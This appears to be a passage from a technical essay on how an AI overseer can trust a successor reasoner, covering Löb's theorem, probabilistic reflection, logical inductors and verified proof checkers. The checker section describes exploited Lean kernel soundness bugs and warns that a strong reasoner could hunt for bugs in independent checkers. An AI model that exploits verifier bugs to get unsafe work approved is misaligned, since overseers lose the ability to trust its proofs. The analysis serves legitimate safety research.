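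### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky showed in 2013 how an agent could act on such a false promise. The agent has to make sure that someone presses a button on at least one day. Each day it presses the button unless it can prove that someone will press it later. Suppose that on day n it reasons in Uₙ.

On day 0, the agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have proved in U₁ that a later agent will press it. According to U₀, whatever U₁ proves is true. The agent concludes that someone will press the button tomorrow or later, so it doesn't need to press today. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way about the day after. As a result, no agent ever presses the button, even though every agent has a proof that someone will.

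An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic every day escapes the paradox because, by Löb's theorem, it cannot get from "tomorrow's agent will have a proof that the button will be pressed" to "the button will be pressed". So unless it finds some other proof, it presses the button today. A deadline would also remove the paradox, because on the last day there is no later agent to rely on.

### The parametric device

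Another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's devices works rather like a deadline whose date nobody specifies. To a sound theory T they add a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number without saying which. The new theory, Tκ, has a further axiom for each statement φ:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Tκ can thus draw conclusions from its own proofs, but doing so lowers κ by one. It cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so it cannot derive the full soundness schema.

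Suppose an agent may act only after proving in Tκ that no harm will follow within κ steps. It wants to hand over to a successor that has the same theory and rule and will act one step from now. The successor will act only if it has proved that no harm follows within κ steps of its action. From this, the agent can conclude only that no harm follows within κ − 1 steps of that action. But because the successor acts one step later, this covers the κ steps from now that the agent's own rule requires, provided the handover itself is harmless. The successor can approve the next machine in the same way, and the axioms don't get weaker with each handover.

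Induction on κ shows that the new axiom is safe. When κ = 0, the axiom is trivially true, so every axiom of Tκ is true and so is everything Tκ proves. The axiom is therefore also true when κ = 1, because all it requires there is that whatever Tκ proves is true for κ = 0. This makes Tκ sound for κ = 1, and the same argument applies to each later value. Whatever Tκ proves thus holds for every value of κ, so a proof of "no harm within κ steps" rules out harm within any number of steps.

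The button causes no trouble here. Suppose tomorrow's agent proves "if κ > 0, a press will come". Today's agent can infer only "if κ > 1, a press will come". This is weaker than the statement it needs, so it cannot use that argument to justify putting off the press.

The drawback is that the guarantee comes from outside the agent. The overseer has to believe that T is sound and make the argument about κ in a theory that can define truth for T. The agent cannot do this itself, and it isn't clear what it would believe about κ, or what it would mean for the agent to believe it. The device shows that approval of equals is possible in principle, but it is far from a design for a machine.

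### Giving up rules of reasoning

One could also block Löb's proof by removing the nesting rule, which the proof needs. Ahrenbach constructs two "Löb-safe" logics of knowledge and belief in which an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, or believe something without believing that it believes it. These logics must also drop the rule that an agent who doesn't know something knows that it doesn't know it, because that rule, combined with the principle that knowledge is true, implies the nesting rule for knowledge.

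The agent still draws simple inferences, knows whatever the logic proves, and has no contradictory beliefs, and whatever it knows is true. Ahrenbach adds a mild condition on what an agent can think about a claim it believes. In one logic, it must not believe that it doesn't know the claim, and in the other, it must not know that it doesn't know the claim. A stronger condition, that agents believe they know everything they believe, would restore nesting for belief, but Ahrenbach calls it overconfident.

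This blocks Löb's argument, but not a shorter paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know D, which makes D true. This argument is a proof of D in the logic, and the agent knows everything provable in the logic, so it also knows D, which is a contradiction.

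The argument doesn't use nesting, and both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the rules it does use. The logics are therefore consistent only if they exclude sentences like D, but Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents should allow self-reference. A designer who agrees has to also give up either the principle that knowledge is true or the rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves. The paradox doesn't affect the part of the logics that covers belief, since they contain no principle that beliefs are true.

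A machine that works by proofs in Peano arithmetic would need a weaker arithmetic to drop nesting, because nesting follows from Peano arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency, in a suitable formulation, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, which is a serious limitation for reasoning about programs.

### Proving the parts sound

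Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property a formula can express. Any proof uses only finitely many of them. For each finite set of its axioms, Peano arithmetic proves that the set is consistent, and that any given statement is true if it follows from the set.

The proof depends on partial definitions of truth. Peano arithmetic can define truth for statements up to any fixed complexity, measured roughly by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate, but not for all statements at once. One can rearrange a proof from finitely many axioms so that every line stays below some fixed complexity. Peano arithmetic can then show that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, and therefore that the conclusion is true.

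An overseer who works in Peano arithmetic can approve in advance a much faster reasoner that uses only, say, the first thousand axioms. Those axioms may be enough for ordinary claims about programs. But the restricted reasoner cannot approve another that uses the same axioms, so if it has to delegate by the same method, each successor must again be weaker than the one that approved it.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, even though it can prove that each finite set of its axioms is consistent. Let F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on be larger and larger finite sets that eventually include every axiom. A contradiction in Peano arithmetic would use finitely many axioms, so it would already appear in one of these sets. A single proof that all the sets are consistent would therefore show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Peano arithmetic can only give a separate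 proof for each set.

But the proofs for F₁, F₂ and F₃ are different, and they need more and more complicated definitions of truth. A proof has finite length, so it cannot include all of them and would need one argument that works for every n. Peano arithmetic does have one argument for the statement "for every n, Peano arithmetic proves that Fₙ is consistent". To get from there to "for every n, Fₙ is consistent", it would need the added assumption that what it proves is true. Weaver describes the same gap for a machine that can prove every case of a rule but not the rule itself.

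The logician Sergei Artemov disputes the usual conclusion that the consistency of Peano arithmetic can't be proved by its own means. He argues that it is enough to have a procedure that produces a proof for each case, and a proof in Peano arithmetic that the procedure always works. An overseer may find this persuasive, but anyone who accepts all the cases because of the procedure is relying on Peano arithmetic to prove only true things.

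### Verifying the checker

Kleppmann describes the proof checker as a small amount of code that is itself verified. This is truer of some systems than others, and every verification has had to assume something.

The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant, has only about 400 lines of code. In 2006 its creator, John Harrison, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel that left out the rules for introducing definitions. Gödel's second theorem ruled out a full proof, so Harrison proved two related results. Ordinary HOL Light proves that its logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. With an added axiom that supplies a much larger set, HOL Light proves that the whole logic is consistent. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof that extends to the machine code. That proof assumes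 a set theory strong enough to interpret the logic.

In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Rocq's core language and proved in Rocq that it follows the language's rules. They had to assume some properties of the rules, in particular that computations in the language always terminate. They also noted that users had found about one critical bug a year in the ordinary kernel.

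In 2019, Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of an earlier version of Lean, the proof assistant used for the Fermat proof, is consistent if set theory is consistent with the existence of certain very large infinite sets. Carneiro later wrote a checker for Lean in Lean and began to prove it correct. These results concern Lean's rules or a separate checker, so a mistake in the main kernel's code can still let a false theorem through.

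On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (Lean 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, but it exploited another kernel bug, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix an hour after the report.

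The software underneath a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The tests revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program ran on but the proof did not cover.

Running a second, independent checker protects well against accidents, but less well against a reasoner that looks for bugs in both checkers. A stronger reasoner may well be better at finding those bugs than the people who wrote the checkers. One independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but according to Lean's release notes, Kumar also showed how a single proof could exploit that bug and a separate one in nanoda at the same time.

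## Replacing proof by probability

Every method so far requires the reasoner to have a proof. An overseer who has only the 97% estimate needs a standard for probabilities instead. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the proof of Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities, even though a reasoner with beliefs about its own probabilities can also form self-referring sentences.

### Where Löb's argument breaks

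We can see why by replacing "T proves φ" in Löb's proof with "my probability for φ is at least 0.9", or another threshold below 1. Two of the three provability conditions need little change. The checking condition becomes that a reasoner that proves A can also prove that its probability for A is above any chosen number below 1. For the combining condition, a reasoner that gives A → B a probability of at least 0.98 and A at least 0.97 gives B at least 0.95, because the shortfalls from 1 add up to at most 0.05.

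Nesting fails because a reasoner whose probability for A is exactly 0.95 may be unable to rule out that it is slightly lower. Armstrong therefore lets the reasoner conclude, with near certainty, only that the probability is at least some slightly smaller number. The difference can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

Suppose the reasoner can prove "if my probability for φ is at least 0.9, then φ". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if my probability for L is at least 0.95, then φ". With a slack of 0.01, the steps of Löb's proof lead to "if my probability for L is at least 0.96, then φ". In the original proof, the corresponding line was L itself, and φ followed. Here the line is weaker than L because it doesn't cover probabilities between 0.95 and 0.96, and a smaller slack would narrow this gap without closing it.

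The theorem itself also fails for such a reasoner. The reasoner can prove 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that its probability for 0 ≠ 1 is at least 0.95. If it knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is at most 0.05. It can then prove "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the "if" part is false. A consistent theory cannot prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs, because it cannot rule out that it proves both 0 = 1 and 0 ≠ 1. A reasoner that knows its probabilities add up has in effect assumed that this cannot happen.

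This doesn't give the overseer a new soundness schema. The rule "whatever I give 90% is true" would be wrong, since about one in ten such claims should be false. Armstrong also took the adjusted rules as reasonable assumptions, and showing that some probability assignment can be accurate about itself requires a separate argument.

### A language that contains its own probabilities

The obstacle is Alfred Tarski's theorem, from the 1930s, that no consistent language that can express arithmetic can define its own truth. If it could define a predicate that held of exactly the true sentences, it could also express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true".

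One response is to build a tower of languages, each defining truth for the one below. Another is to count some sentences as neither true nor false. According to the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, the second response leaves a great many useful self-referring statements undefined along with the paradoxical ones. In that paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász instead asked whether a language could contain its own probability function.

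The models of a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, are the structures in which its axioms hold. Let a total weight of 1 be spread over these models, and let P(φ) be the weight of those in which the sentence φ is true. Any P defined this way is coherent. It satisfies the ordinary laws of probability and assigns probability 1 to everything T proves.

Next, add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities, including those of other sentences that contain the symbol. Nothing yet connects the symbol to the function. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out, a coherent P could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 0 to the sentence "P(φ) = 1". Probabilistic reflection excludes this. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

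If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A reasoner whose credence in φ is 0.97 is therefore certain that this credence lies between 0.96 and 0.98, and also between 0.96999 and 0.97001, but it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.97. The converse also holds, with a small loss of precision. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to its credence being between a and b inclusive, then the credence is in that range.

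### A sentence about its own probability

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5". No reasoner with coherent credences can know its exact credence in G. If it knew that its credence was below 0.5, it would be certain of G, so its credence would be 1. If it knew that its credence was 0.5 or more, it would be certain that G is false, so its credence would be 0.

Under probabilistic reflection, the same reasoning excludes every value except 0.5:

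- If P(G) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that it is below 0.5. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that it is above 0.5. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) = 0.5, the reasoner is certain only that P(G) lies in every interval around 0.5, however narrow. G may still be true or false.

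So P(G) must be 0.5. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", the reasoner also thinks it 50% likely that its credence in G is below 0.5, by less than any positive fraction. Yudkowsky uses a threshold of 30% in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. In that case, the reasoner thinks it 30% likely that its credence is a tiny bit below 0.3 and 70% likely that it is a tiny bit above.

An outside observer who knows that P(G) is exactly 0.5 can see that G is false, but the reasoner can't, even though it is certain of everything T proves.

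Exact self-trust fails for G. On the supposition that P(G) is below 0.5, a reasoner that followed van Fraassen's rule would give G a probability below 0.5. But on that supposition G is certain:

P(G | P(G) < 0.5) = 1.

Given instead that P(G) is at least 0.5, the probability of G is 0. In both cases the reasoner should do the opposite of what its own credence suggests.

This can happen without a specially built sentence. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) traces the problem to cases where an agent's credence in a claim is evidence about that claim. Suppose attackers read the reasoner's published forecasts and strike only the programs it considers less than 50% likely to be attacked. If the reasoner publishes 40% for a program, the overseer should be sure an attack is coming.

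Much weaker forms of self-trust also lead to paradox. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, assumes only that one should give credence 0 to the combination "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let Z be equivalent to "the rational credence in Z is 0". The combination "Z, and the rational credence in Z is 0" is then equivalent to Z, so by the assumption the rational credence in Z is 0. But Z is equivalent to that conclusion, so this argument proves Z, and a proved statement should not have credence 0. The argument doesn't use proof by contradiction, so dropping that rule from logic would not block it.

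Christiano and colleagues' scheme avoids the contradiction by making the reasoner slightly wrong about itself. Here Z is the sentence "P(Z) = 0", where P(Z) is the reasoner's credence in Z. The scheme gives Z probability 0, but the reasoner is certain that P(Z) is positive and smaller than every fraction 1/n, so it never concludes that P(Z) is exactly 0 and that Z is therefore true. The drawback is that the reasoner gives probability 0 to Z even though Z is true of its real credences.

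### Why such an assignment exists

The proof must still show that a single P can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once. Any coherent candidate that assigns probability 1 to T's axioms has a description, which is the list of all true statements about it of the form a < P(φ) < b. Some coherent assignments give probability 1 to every statement in this description, because the symbol for P can be interpreted as the candidate's actual values. These assignments may differ from the candidate, so the proof needs a P that assigns probability 1 to every statement in its own description.

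For G alone, one can plot y against x, where x is the candidate's probability for G and y is the probability that an assignment certain of the candidate's description gives to G. The value of y is 1 when x is below 0.5 and 0 when x is above 0.5. At x = 0.5, the description contains only intervals around 0.5, so it doesn't settle G, and y can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph therefore runs along y = 1, drops vertically at x = 0.5, where it crosses the diagonal y = x, and continues along y = 0. With exact descriptions, y would be 0 at x = 0.5, so the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal.

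An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point for all sentences at once. The theorem requires the space of candidate assignments to be convex and compact. The space is convex because a weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is compact, which roughly means that any infinite sequence of candidates must cluster around some candidate. The theorem also requires that the assignments giving probability 1 to any given description form a nonempty convex set, and they do.

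Finally, the graph must be closed, meaning that if candidates approach P, and assignments certain of their descriptions approach Q, then Q is certain of P's description. This holds because the principle uses open intervals. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does the value of φ under every candidate close enough to P. The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute one.

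### What the assignment cannot do

No program can compute such a P, even roughly. Suppose a program always came within 0.1 of the right value. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "the program's answer for S is below 0.5". If the answer is below 0.5, a record of the run proves S, so P(S) = 1. Otherwise the record refutes S, so P(S) = 0. Either way the program is off by at least 0.5. This difficulty comes from coherence alone and would remain without a reflection principle. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* concludes that any computable probability distribution must give some probability to inconsistent outcomes.

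The reasoner in the overseer's example fails the coherence standard because it reports a probability of 97% for the claim about memory errors. Coherence requires logical omniscience, so a coherent P that is certain of Peano arithmetic's axioms would give that claim a probability of 1 or 0.

A reasoner that satisfies the principle also cannot be certain that it does so for every sentence. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) < 1", and suppose the reasoner were certain of the general principle. It could reason that if P(H) were below 1, it would be certain of that, and therefore certain of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. From this contradiction it would become certain that P(H) = 1, and so that H is false. But if it is certain that H is false, P(H) is actually 0, so by the principle it is certain that P(H) < 0.1. No coherent reasoner can be certain of both P(H) = 1 and P(H) < 0.1.

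The reasoner can still be certain of each individual case, much as Peano arithmetic proves each finite set of its axioms consistent without proving that all of them together are consistent. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a contradiction from a minimal theory of probability plus an even narrower principle, "whatever has probability 1 has probability 1 of having probability 1". The derivation requires the reasoner to be certain of the principle, so it doesn't rule out that the principle is true but the reasoner isn't certain of it.

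A reasoner cannot start with a small credence in its own principle and strengthen it by conditioning, as *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows. A coherent P that satisfies the principle must give probability 0 to the conjunction of its own coherence and the general principle. Some other coherent assignments give both probability 1, but they violate the principle. So if a reasoner with coherent credences is certain that it is coherent and satisfies probabilistic reflection, the overseer can conclude that it does not satisfy the principle.

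The scheme also has trouble with infinite families of statements. The reasoner is certain that P(Z) is positive, and therefore that P(Z) is greater than 1/n for some whole number n. But for each n, it is also certain that P(Z) is less than 1/n. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, calls this a bad failure of the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it.

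For this reason, the button problem returns. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, agents using the scheme can each be certain that a later agent will press the button, even though none ever does. A suggested remedy is to consider only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference.

Restricting the models to the ordinary whole numbers would restore the condition for statements of arithmetic, but then no formula of arithmetic could define the probability assignment. The assignment would give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0, so a formula that defined it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains this for a standard framework of this kind.

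Even passing this test perfectly would show little about a reasoner's accuracy. Let T be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Goodstein's theorem is false. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is T, and the existence proof applies to T. The resulting reasoner knows its own credences to any desired precision, yet it is certain that Goodstein's theorem, a true statement about whole numbers, is false.

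### Whether a rational reasoner must be coherent

Christiano and colleagues keep the laws of probability and give up exact self-knowledge. The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 for considering the opposite choice. Suppose a rational person can be more than 50% confident that their credence in a claim is at least 0.5 when it is, and more than 50% confident that it isn't when it isn't.

This rules out a credence in G below 0.5, because the person would then be more than 50% confident that it is below 0.5. That is what G states, so their credence in G would also be above 0.5. A credence of at least 0.5 is possible, but the person would then be more than 50% confident that G is false, so their credences in G and its negation would add up to more than 1, which violates the laws of probability. If such a person can be rational, rationality does not always require coherence.

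Caie also argued that the usual defenses of the probability laws fail once self-reference is possible. One defense appeals to accuracy. A person's error is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, where true statements count as 1 and false ones as 0. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in both G and its negation has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, since G is then false. No coherent pair of credences has a lower error, but the incoherent pair of 0.5 in G and 1 in its negation has an error of only 0.25.

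The calculation is right, but it compares people in different situations, because a person's credence in G determines whether G is true. A person can therefore reduce their error by choosing a credence that makes G easy to judge, which is different from responding well to evidence. Caie's condition is also demanding because, as Schechter notes, it requires a person to distinguish perfectly between credences just above and just below 0.5. Under probabilistic reflection, the reasoner has credence 0.5 in G and is only 50% confident that this credence is at least 0.5.

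Campbell-Moore argues that banning sentences like G, though simpler, would exclude too much. One way to ban them is to use a separate notion of probability for each level of language, but this makes it hard to express ordinary claims such as "Annie is certain that Billy is uncertain about something". Self-reference can also arise by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for Prime Minister, expresses low confidence in everything the eventual winner says today. If Smith wins, the remark applies to itself.

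Campbell-Moore instead restates the self-knowledge principle: if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least r, then it is certain that the probability is at least r. The underlying theory extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which builds up the true sentences in stages, starting with sentences about ordinary facts, then sentences about the truth of those sentences, and so on. The liar sentence never receives a truth value. The theory assigns probabilities similarly, using a set of possible worlds, and a sentence like G may get only a range of values instead of a single number. "P(G) is less than 0.5" is then neither true nor false, so the revised principle does not apply to it and the contradiction disappears.

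This approach can satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, which Christiano and colleagues' scheme cannot. But its axioms capture the whole theory only with a rule that draws one conclusion from infinitely many premises, which no machine can carry out. An overseer would also need a way to act on a range. Bowen recommends suspending judgment in such cases, but the overseer still has to decide whether to install the program.

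### What an overseer could check

Probabilistic reflection gives the overseer almost nothing to test directly, because it covers infinitely many sentences and no real reasoner can meet the coherence requirement that goes with it. The overseer could spot-check the reasoner by asking how confident it is in a claim, and then how confident it is that this credence lies between 0.96 and 0.98. A wrong answer to the second question would show that the reasoner doesn't know its own credences. But a machine would pass this test if it answered 97% to every question about programs and correctly reported that it always did so.

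The 2013 existence proof shows that a reasoner can have a rich set of beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction, as long as those beliefs are allowed an arbitrarily small error. This matters because the arguments of Tarski and Löb might have suggested that any such set must be contradictory.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) later used the same idea. It describes an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability that a machine will return 1, even if that machine consults the oracle. If a machine asks whether it will return 1 with probability above 0.5 and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers, the oracle can avoid contradiction by answering at random.

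Yudkowsky cautioned in 2013 that the result had not resolved the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a computable version and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent could use it. A computable reasoner cannot be fully coherent at any given moment and can only approach coherence over time. Logical inductors do this, and their credences in sentences like G settle near the threshold.

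## Trusting one's own later beliefs: logical inductors

A logical inductor is a program that assigns credences to the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, and revises them day by day as it receives more theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines logical inductors, shows how to build one, and proves that every logical inductor has an approximate form of self-trust.

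### Credences as prices

Each sentence φ corresponds to a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. Its price for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is its credence in φ on that day.

A separate program, the deductive process, slowly publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to give theorems high prices before they appear.

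A trader is a strategy that specifies orders for each day n. The time it takes to write them can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n², which rules out strategies that rely on brute-force computation. The size of an order may depend on current and past prices, but only continuously. If a trader buys 100 shares at 59 cents and none at 60, its order must shrink gradually between those prices.

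Most sentences are undecided on any given day, so it isn't obvious what a trader's shares are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every "plausible" world, meaning every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Many of these worlds are impossible, but nobody has proved it yet. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and plausible worlds, the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount but rises above every limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

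Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day has some money at risk until the deductive process publishes the theorem, and after that gains 50 cents every day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that can never be proved or disproved. If it buys ten shares of one such sentence, φ, at 20 cents and ten of another, ψ, at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

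Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. The usual condition is too strong for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee a profit. The new criterion covers only bookmakers who compute efficiently, and it allows the reasoner to lose any finite amount to each of them.

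### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm simulates the traders and looks for prices at which they can't make money, in four steps.

1. It lists all efficient traders by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that overruns its limit places no orders that day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
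3. It adds the copies together into one large trader, giving the k-th trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink fast enough that the large trader's total possible loss is finite. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too.
4. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader's orders would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so the large trader never exploits the market, and neither does anyone else.

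The fourth step depends on continuity. Suppose a rule raises the price of every share the large trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, provided the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one that is close enough.

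### What an inductor expects of its later beliefs

The theorems about trust concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., one for each day. An efficient program must be able to write the sentences down, though they may be very hard to prove or disprove. Let f(n) be a day after n. The function f can grow very fast, but a trader must be able to recognize day f(n) when it arrives. Let Eₙ(X) be the inductor's expectation on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1, calculated from its prices for statements such as "X > 0.1" and "X > 0.2". We write A ≈ B when the difference between A and B goes to zero as n grows.

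The first result is that an inductor expects no net change in its credences:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)).

On day n, a logical inductor's credence in a sentence φ is about equal to the credence it expects to have on a later day f(n). To see why, suppose φ costs 10 cents on the inductor's market, while a contract that pays φ's later price costs 30 cents. A trader can buy φ, sell the contract and keep the 20-cent difference. On the later day, the trader sells φ for exactly what it owes on the contract. The match between current and expected later credence is a version of the martingale property, which researchers have also tested for in language models.

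The second result concerns the consistency of the theory whose theorems the inductor learns. Write Con(k) for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with k or fewer symbols". For every computable function g,

Pₙ(Con(g(n))) ≈ 1.

On day n, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of g(n) symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, g can grow as fast as the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too long to write out in digits. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem. Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove that it is consistent for proofs of every length, so the inductor's credence in that statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

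The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than the inductor's own. An inductor given only theorems of Peano arithmetic still comes to expect no short contradiction in set theory. This would help with the claim about memory errors. If a reasoner proved in set theory that an unsafe program is safe, set theory would contain a contradiction whose length has a computable bound. An overseer confident that set theory has no contradiction that short can be confident that a program the reasoner has proved safe is safe.

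A machine that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would also pass this test. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore add that if an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, an inductor eventually learns to give a low credence to each one's consistency as it is listed, perhaps long before anyone could find the contradiction.

The third result is the self-trust theorem. Its rough form is

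Pₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that goes to zero". If the inductor supposes that its later credence will be above p, its present credence on that supposition is at least about p. Total Trust, a rule for deferring to other reasoners, has the same threshold form.

### A late digit of π

Yuan asks what the 10^100th digit of π is. Most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%, although the digit is fixed and, when Yuan wrote in 2016, nobody had proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if no efficient strategy can predict a series of late digits, an inductor's credence that each one is a 7 also approaches 10%.

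Let φ be "this digit is a 7", and suppose the inductor's credence in φ today is 0.1. The inductor also gives a 50% chance that a fast method will report the digit before day f(n). The method is right 91% of the time, and its errors are spread equally over the other nine digits. The later price of φ then has three possible values.

| By day f(n) | Chance, seen from today | Later price of φ |
|---|---|---|
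| The method reports a 7 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| The method reports another digit | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| The method reports nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The expected later price is 0.05 × 0.91 + 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.10, the same as today's. The inductor expects its credence to change, perhaps by a lot, but not to rise on average.

The later price exceeds a threshold of 0.9 only if the method reports a 7, which has a chance of 0.05. The chance that this happens and φ is true is 0.05 × 0.91 = 0.0455. The present credence in φ, given a later price above 0.9, is therefore 0.0455 / 0.05 = 0.91, which is above the threshold, as self-trust requires. The inductor can hold this conditional credence today even though its unconditional credence in φ is only 0.1.

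### The trader who would profit if self-trust failed

Suppose instead that self-trust fails. The market sells the share "φ is true and φ's later price is above 0.9" for only 2 cents, while the share "φ's later price is above 0.9" still costs 5 cents. Its credence in φ, conditional on the later price being above 0.9, is therefore 0.4. A trader can then do the following.

1. Today it buys one of the first shares for 2 cents and sells nine-tenths of one of the second for 4.5 cents. It is now 2.5 cents ahead.
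2. If the later price turns out to be 0.9 or less, both shares pay nothing and the trader keeps the 2.5 cents.
3. If the later price is 0.91, the trader owes 90 cents on the share it sold. It raises 91 cents by selling a share of φ. The share it bought in step 1 now pays exactly when φ is true, so it covers whatever the trader may owe on φ.

The trader gains 2.5 or 3.5 cents and needs no information about π. If the market made the same mistake with one digit after another, the trader could repeat the deal each time the last one settled, and its profit would grow without limit while it risked only a small amount at any moment. A logical inductor can therefore make only finitely many mistakes of this size.

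Garrabrant and colleagues derive the theorem from their other results and don't describe a trader for it. The strategy here adapts the one in their proof that prices converge, where a trader buys a share whenever its price is low and sells it whenever its price is high.

### Why the threshold has to be soft

With a sharp threshold, the theorem would fail for some liar-type sentences, just as exact self-trust fails for G. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "on day f(n), the price of L will be below 0.5". Supposing that the later price is at least 0.5, the inductor's credence in L should be 0, because L is then false.

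The trader from the last example can't profit from this. The share "L is true and its later price is at least 0.5" is worthless and costs nothing. The share "L's later price is at least 0.5" costs about 50 cents, so the trader receives 25 cents for selling half of one. On the later day, it needs to sell a whole share of L if the price is at least 0.5 and none if it is lower. But the price is then so close to 0.5 that a strategy that tapers off sells almost the same amount in both cases. If it sells half a share of L, it receives another 25 cents. If the price is just above 0.5, L is false and the trader owes 50 cents on the half share it sold earlier. If the price is just below 0.5, L is true and the trader owes 50 cents on the half share of L. Either way, it receives 50 cents in total and pays out 50 cents.

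The actual theorem replaces the sharp condition "later price above p" with a weight that rises gradually:

- 0 if the later price x is at most p
- (x − p)/δ if x is between p and p + δ
- 1 if x is above p + δ.

The width δ can shrink toward zero as n grows. If W is this weight and 1(φₙ) is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, the theorem is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · W) ≳ p · Eₙ(W).

The trader now has to sell only W shares of φₙ on the later day. This amount varies continuously with the price, so the trader can carry out the plan. If Eₙ(W) isn't close to zero, dividing both sides by it gives the rough version above.

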